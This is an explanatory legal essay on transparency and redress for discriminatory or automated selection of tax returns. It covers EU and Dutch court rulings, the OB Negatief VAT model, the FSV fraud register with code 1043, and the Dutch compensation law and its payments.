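On 27 February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice set out what people can demand to know about an automated decision. The case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the customer asked how the credit company had reached its result.

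The court held that the company had to explain, in a form she could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It could be enough to tell her how far a change in her personal data would have changed the result.

The court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when access would reveal a trade secret. A company that wants to protect such a secret, or another person's data, must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person requesting access may see.

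In a tax audit, this kind of explanation might be that the system would not have picked the father's return if the registry had listed his daughter at his address. He can understand that and act on it. Explaining a deduction this way is riskier, because telling a taxpayer that he would have avoided a check by claiming €400 less would reveal the threshold.

The right to an explanation under this ruling applies only to decisions that Article 22 covers, so it normally doesn't extend to a light check or to a selection that an official has properly reviewed. An authority that adds a human reviewer may therefore also avoid the duty to explain its tool. The GDPR also lets countries restrict access rights by law to protect taxation, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. A blanket refusal would be hard to defend on that basis, but an authority could probably keep a threshold secret.

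### Between secrecy and full disclosure

| What the authority discloses | What the taxpayer can contest | What an evader could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Only the documents it wants | The tax bill | Almost nothing |
| The facts about this taxpayer that caused the flag | A wrong or outdated record | Which outside data the authority checks |
| What change would have avoided the flag | Whether the rule makes sense in this case | Possibly a threshold |
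| All the rules, but only to a judge or regulator | Discrimination, through someone who can see the evidence | Almost nothing |
| All the rules, to everyone | Everything | Thresholds and gaps |

A tax authority could tell each taxpayer which facts caused the flag, publish the general types of data it uses, and let a regulator test the complete screening tool. It could also make thresholds less useful to evaders by checking some smaller deductions at random.

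Dutch tax courts already use a form of judge-only disclosure. An inspector must give the court all documents relevant to the case, but can ask the court to keep some confidential for weighty reasons. This works only if inspectors follow the procedure. In Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), the state secretary described to parliament a review of court rulings from 2025. The review found 60 tax cases in which the parties disputed whether the file was complete. The courts found a breach in 13, and in six of those the administration had left out or blacked out documents without asking for confidentiality.

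In about half of the 13 cases, the taxpayer recovered court fees or legal costs, and the court annulled the tax assessment in only one. The state secretary wrote that none of the missing documents would have changed how the case was seen. The review covered only disputes that reached a published judgment, so it can't show how often taxpayers fail to notice that documents are missing.

### Correct tax bills after unlawful selection

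Suppose a taxpayer obtains proof that an authority chose her return because of her nationality, but the audit also finds that she claimed €2,000 too much. A court must then decide whether she still has to pay the tax on that amount.

In the United States, a taxpayer whose audit selection was flawed would almost certainly still owe any tax found due. Since *Greenberg's Express* (1974), the Tax Court has generally declined to look behind a notice of deficiency to examine why the IRS chose a return. It decides the tax due on the evidence before it, so a flaw in the selection normally doesn't change the result. The exception for unconstitutional conduct seldom helps, because taxpayers can rarely prove such conduct.

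The Dutch Supreme Court set out a more generous exception on 10 December 2021. A woman had deducted alimony and medical costs on her 2014 return. The inspector asked her about them in a letter whose reference number included 1043, a code the administration used for suspected fraud. He then refused the alimony deduction and reduced the one for medical costs. She argued that the selection behind the code was unlawful and could not be a basis for correcting her return.

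She lost, because she had first raised this point at the Supreme Court, which can't investigate new facts. Most of the information about the code had emerged only after the lower court's ruling, so the judges noted that she could ask that court to reopen her case. They also set out some principles for similar disputes, though these did not decide her appeal:

- If an inspector finds an invalid deduction in one year, he may check other years too, even if the administration has stored the finding unlawfully.
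- A breach of privacy law does not by itself cancel a correct tax bill. The taxpayer must claim any damages separately.
- If the check resulted from a criterion that violates the taxpayer's fundamental rights, for example by discriminating on descent, sexual orientation or belief, a judge may find it so improper that the inspector cannot use what it revealed. The inspector then may not correct the return on those points.
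- If the taxpayer gives reasons for thinking this happened, the inspector must give her and the court the data needed to judge it.

The court had to bar the correction itself because excluding evidence would not have helped the taxpayer. She has to prove her own deduction, so it would have remained unproven even if the court had ignored everything the check found. In a criminal trial, by contrast, the prosecution may have no case without its unlawfully obtained evidence.

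Advocate General Niessen, the Supreme Court's legal adviser, had gone further, arguing that the way the administration stored and used the data violated privacy rights and that an unlawful selection made the resulting tax bill unlawful too. Perdaems (2021), in *Risicoselectie en verwerking persoonsgegevens; in uitzonderlijke gevallen gevolgen voor aanslag*, regretted that the court did not respond to Niessen's argument that such an intrusion on privacy needs a precise legal basis. Van der Voort Maarschalk (2021), in *Geen correctie van aangifte als controle voortvloeit uit risicoselectie*, criticized the court's cautious statement that it did not rule out cancellation after discriminatory selection. He argued that using the results of a check that follows such selection should in principle always be unacceptable.

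Cancelling the bill gives an authority a strong reason to avoid discrimination, since it loses the tax it found. It also puts the woman in the same position as someone with an identical return whom the authority did not select. But cancellation benefits only people whose returns needed correcting, so another woman of the same nationality who went through the same check with a correct return would get nothing, although the authority discriminated against both. A payment to everyone the authority selected unlawfully would reach both women, and the authority could still collect the tax they owe. Cancellation is easier to justify as a sanction against the authority than as compensation.

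### The rulings on "OB Negatief"

In 2026, a Dutch business challenged an audit that began with OB Negatief, a risk model for value-added tax (VAT). The District Court of The Hague held that the tax administration could use the model to select the business. According to VATupdate, a tax news site, the court upheld additional assessments for 2018 to 2022, along with penalties and interest, and rejected the claim of discrimination. It found that the model had a sufficient legal basis and enough human oversight, and did not conflict with the GDPR.

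Summaries of the OB Negatief judgments show that many arguments failed. An administrative office objected that algorithmic selection made the whole audit unlawful and that the model was not transparent. VATupdate reports the administration's reply that the model uses only ordinary business data and only picks cases for a person to review. According to another summary, the court also rejected objections to how officials entered during a home visit and to the investigation continuing after the business was dissolved. Drimble's *Algoritmische selectie door de fiscus door de rechterlijke toets* (2026) likewise attributes the outcome to compliance with the GDPR, the human checks and the lack of evidence of discrimination.

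These results fit the Supreme Court's approach. The business would have needed to show a violation of a fundamental right, and it has weaker grounds for that claim when a model uses turnover and VAT refunds than when it uses nationality. Business data can still act as a proxy for nationality, for example if the model gives high scores to a trade in which many immigrants work. To show this, a business would need to know whom else the model selects, and no single taxpayer has that information.

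The data protection authority reached a less favorable conclusion. Dagblad010 reports that in November 2026 the regulator found that the Tax Administration could not demonstrate meaningful human intervention. The court may still be right, since it assessed particular audits and the regulator examined the whole organization. But the regulator's finding suggests that other courts should ask for evidence of what the reviewer did rather than rely on the fact that a person took part.

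### The fraud register and code 1043

Code 1043 and a related register, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV, "fraud signaling facility"), led to the largest Dutch effort to compensate people for unfair selection of their tax returns. From 2012 until 27 February 2020, officials used the FSV to record suspicions, tips and requests for information about some 290,000 people. In the early years, about 4,500 employees had access, according to the Belastingdienst's *Tweede fase in onderzoek gevolgen FSV-registratie*. The register included suspicions but not their outcomes, and the tax administration kept some entries too long.

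The administration concluded that the register had affected about 17,000 people. Some had faced extra checks for longer than necessary, and others had wrongly lost the chance of a payment plan or debt relief. Those affected could receive €375 for each type of consequence. More than 258,000 people received letters saying that the register had not affected them, or that anything that had happened to them had another cause.

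Code 1043 came from a separate process called Selectie aan de Poort ("selection at the gate"), which ran from 2008 to 2020. Staff searched incoming income tax returns for signs of organized fraud, and the code sent suspicious ones for intensive checks. Officials often entered the taxpayer in the FSV register afterward. Because the selection came before the entry, the administration didn't treat it as a consequence of the register, and parliament passed a separate law to compensate people for the selection.

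The accounting firm PwC examined the staff instructions for these searches. The project's final report, *Eindrapportage Aangifte-Selectie* (2024), lists some of what it found:

- For medical expenses, staff were to look for nationalities and neighborhoods with unusual spending patterns.
- If a large medical deduction seemed to be a typing error, the instructions treated it as fraud for young people, on the theory that they were good with computers, and as a matter for an ordinary check for older people.
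- For gifts, the instructions drew attention to mosques. A 2016 instruction classed certain gifts above €1,499 as organized fraud, provided the donor was not of native Dutch origin.

PwC could not establish that staff had selected particular people on these grounds. It did find that quality controls were missing, so people with the same tax details may not have had the same chance of selection.

### The compensation law

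The law took effect on 1 January 2024. It covers returns for 2012 to 2019 that staff had selected through the searches for medical expenses or gifts, marked with code 1043 and recorded in the FSV. Its most important feature is who has to prove what. Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting* (2023), the government's explanatory memorandum, places the burden on the Tax Administration:

1. The administration looks for a tax reason for the selection, such as a deduction above the normal threshold or a mismatch with an employer's data.
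2. If it can't make such a reason plausible, it presumes that the selection may have been discriminatory. The taxpayer doesn't have to prove discrimination.
3. If the check also raised the person's taxable income, the administration pays compensation without waiting for a request.

Missing records count in the taxpayer's favor. The government confirmed to members of parliament in Tweede Kamer's *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* (2023) that a person qualifies if the administration no longer has enough information to show a tax reason. In the dispute over the RAM lists, by contrast, lost records made it harder for people to obtain redress.

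The payment depends on the correction to income, not on the extra tax:

payment = increase in taxable income × (1 + interest rate for the year of the correction)

The interest rate ranges from 43% for corrections made in 2013 to 16% for those made in 2020. If an official disallowed a €2,400 deduction in 2017, the rate is 28% and the taxpayer receives €2,400 × 1.28 = €3,072. At an illustrative tax rate of 37%, the correction had cost the taxpayer only €888 in tax.

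The government chose this generous formula because a higher income can also reduce benefits, and reconstructing every household's benefits back to 2012 would have taken years. In rare cases the formula still paid too little, because housing benefit had a hard income limit in those years and a small correction could cost a tenant the entire benefit. People in this position can ask for an additional payment. The law also covers corrections in other years if the original selection was the only reason for them.

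Members of several parties asked why everyone should not receive the same amount. The government answered that it wanted to put people in roughly the position of someone with similar tax details whom staff had not selected. It added that one person's correction might be €100 and another's €1,000. That is consistent with cancelling the correction, but it has the same odd result, because the person with the largest disallowed deduction gets the most even if the deduction was invalid.

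A wrongly flagged taxpayer who proved that the deduction was correct gets nothing, because the check did not raise that person's taxable income. The same applies to someone who lost at first but won on appeal. The law therefore compensates people for the tax consequences of a suspect selection, but not for the time, worry and cost of the check. They can claim those losses separately if they can prove them.

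### Who received compensation

The administration reviewed 26,370 returns from 23,952 people, 11,864 of the returns by hand. Of the 18,917 people in the final count, 2,288 (about 12%) were entitled to compensation. In October 2023, partway through the review, the government had expected about 3,500 people to be entitled.

| People entitled to compensation | Number | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Paid by September 2024 | 1,760 | €7.14 million |
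| Had died | 470 | €2.20 million |
| No known bank account | 33 | €0.12 million |
| No known address | 17 | €0.10 million |
| Refused payment, or payment in progress | 8 | €0.03 million |
| Total | 2,288 | €9.59 million |

Payments averaged about €4,050 and ranged from €2.80 to more than €48,000. Because the administration searched for eligible people itself, it reached many who would probably never have applied. The American system of appeals and reconsideration can't reach such people. But one in five of those entitled had died before they were paid, and a scheme for their surviving relatives was still outstanding when the project closed in September 2024.

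The parts of the scheme that required people to act worked less well. The review identified 128 people who should receive an additional payment, but only 80 had been paid by September 2024. People had also filed 38 claims for other damage, none of which the administration had completed.

Some recipients did not understand the letters. One thought she had to pay the money back, and another wanted to know more specifically why officials had selected her. The administration was paying many people because it could not establish why it had selected them, so it couldn't have answered that question for them.

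Like the RAM inquiry, the review may have missed some discrimination, because reviewers only checked whether each file contained a tax reason for the selection. A medical deduction above the threshold was enough to justify a selection, even if staff had passed over similar returns from people of other nationalities.
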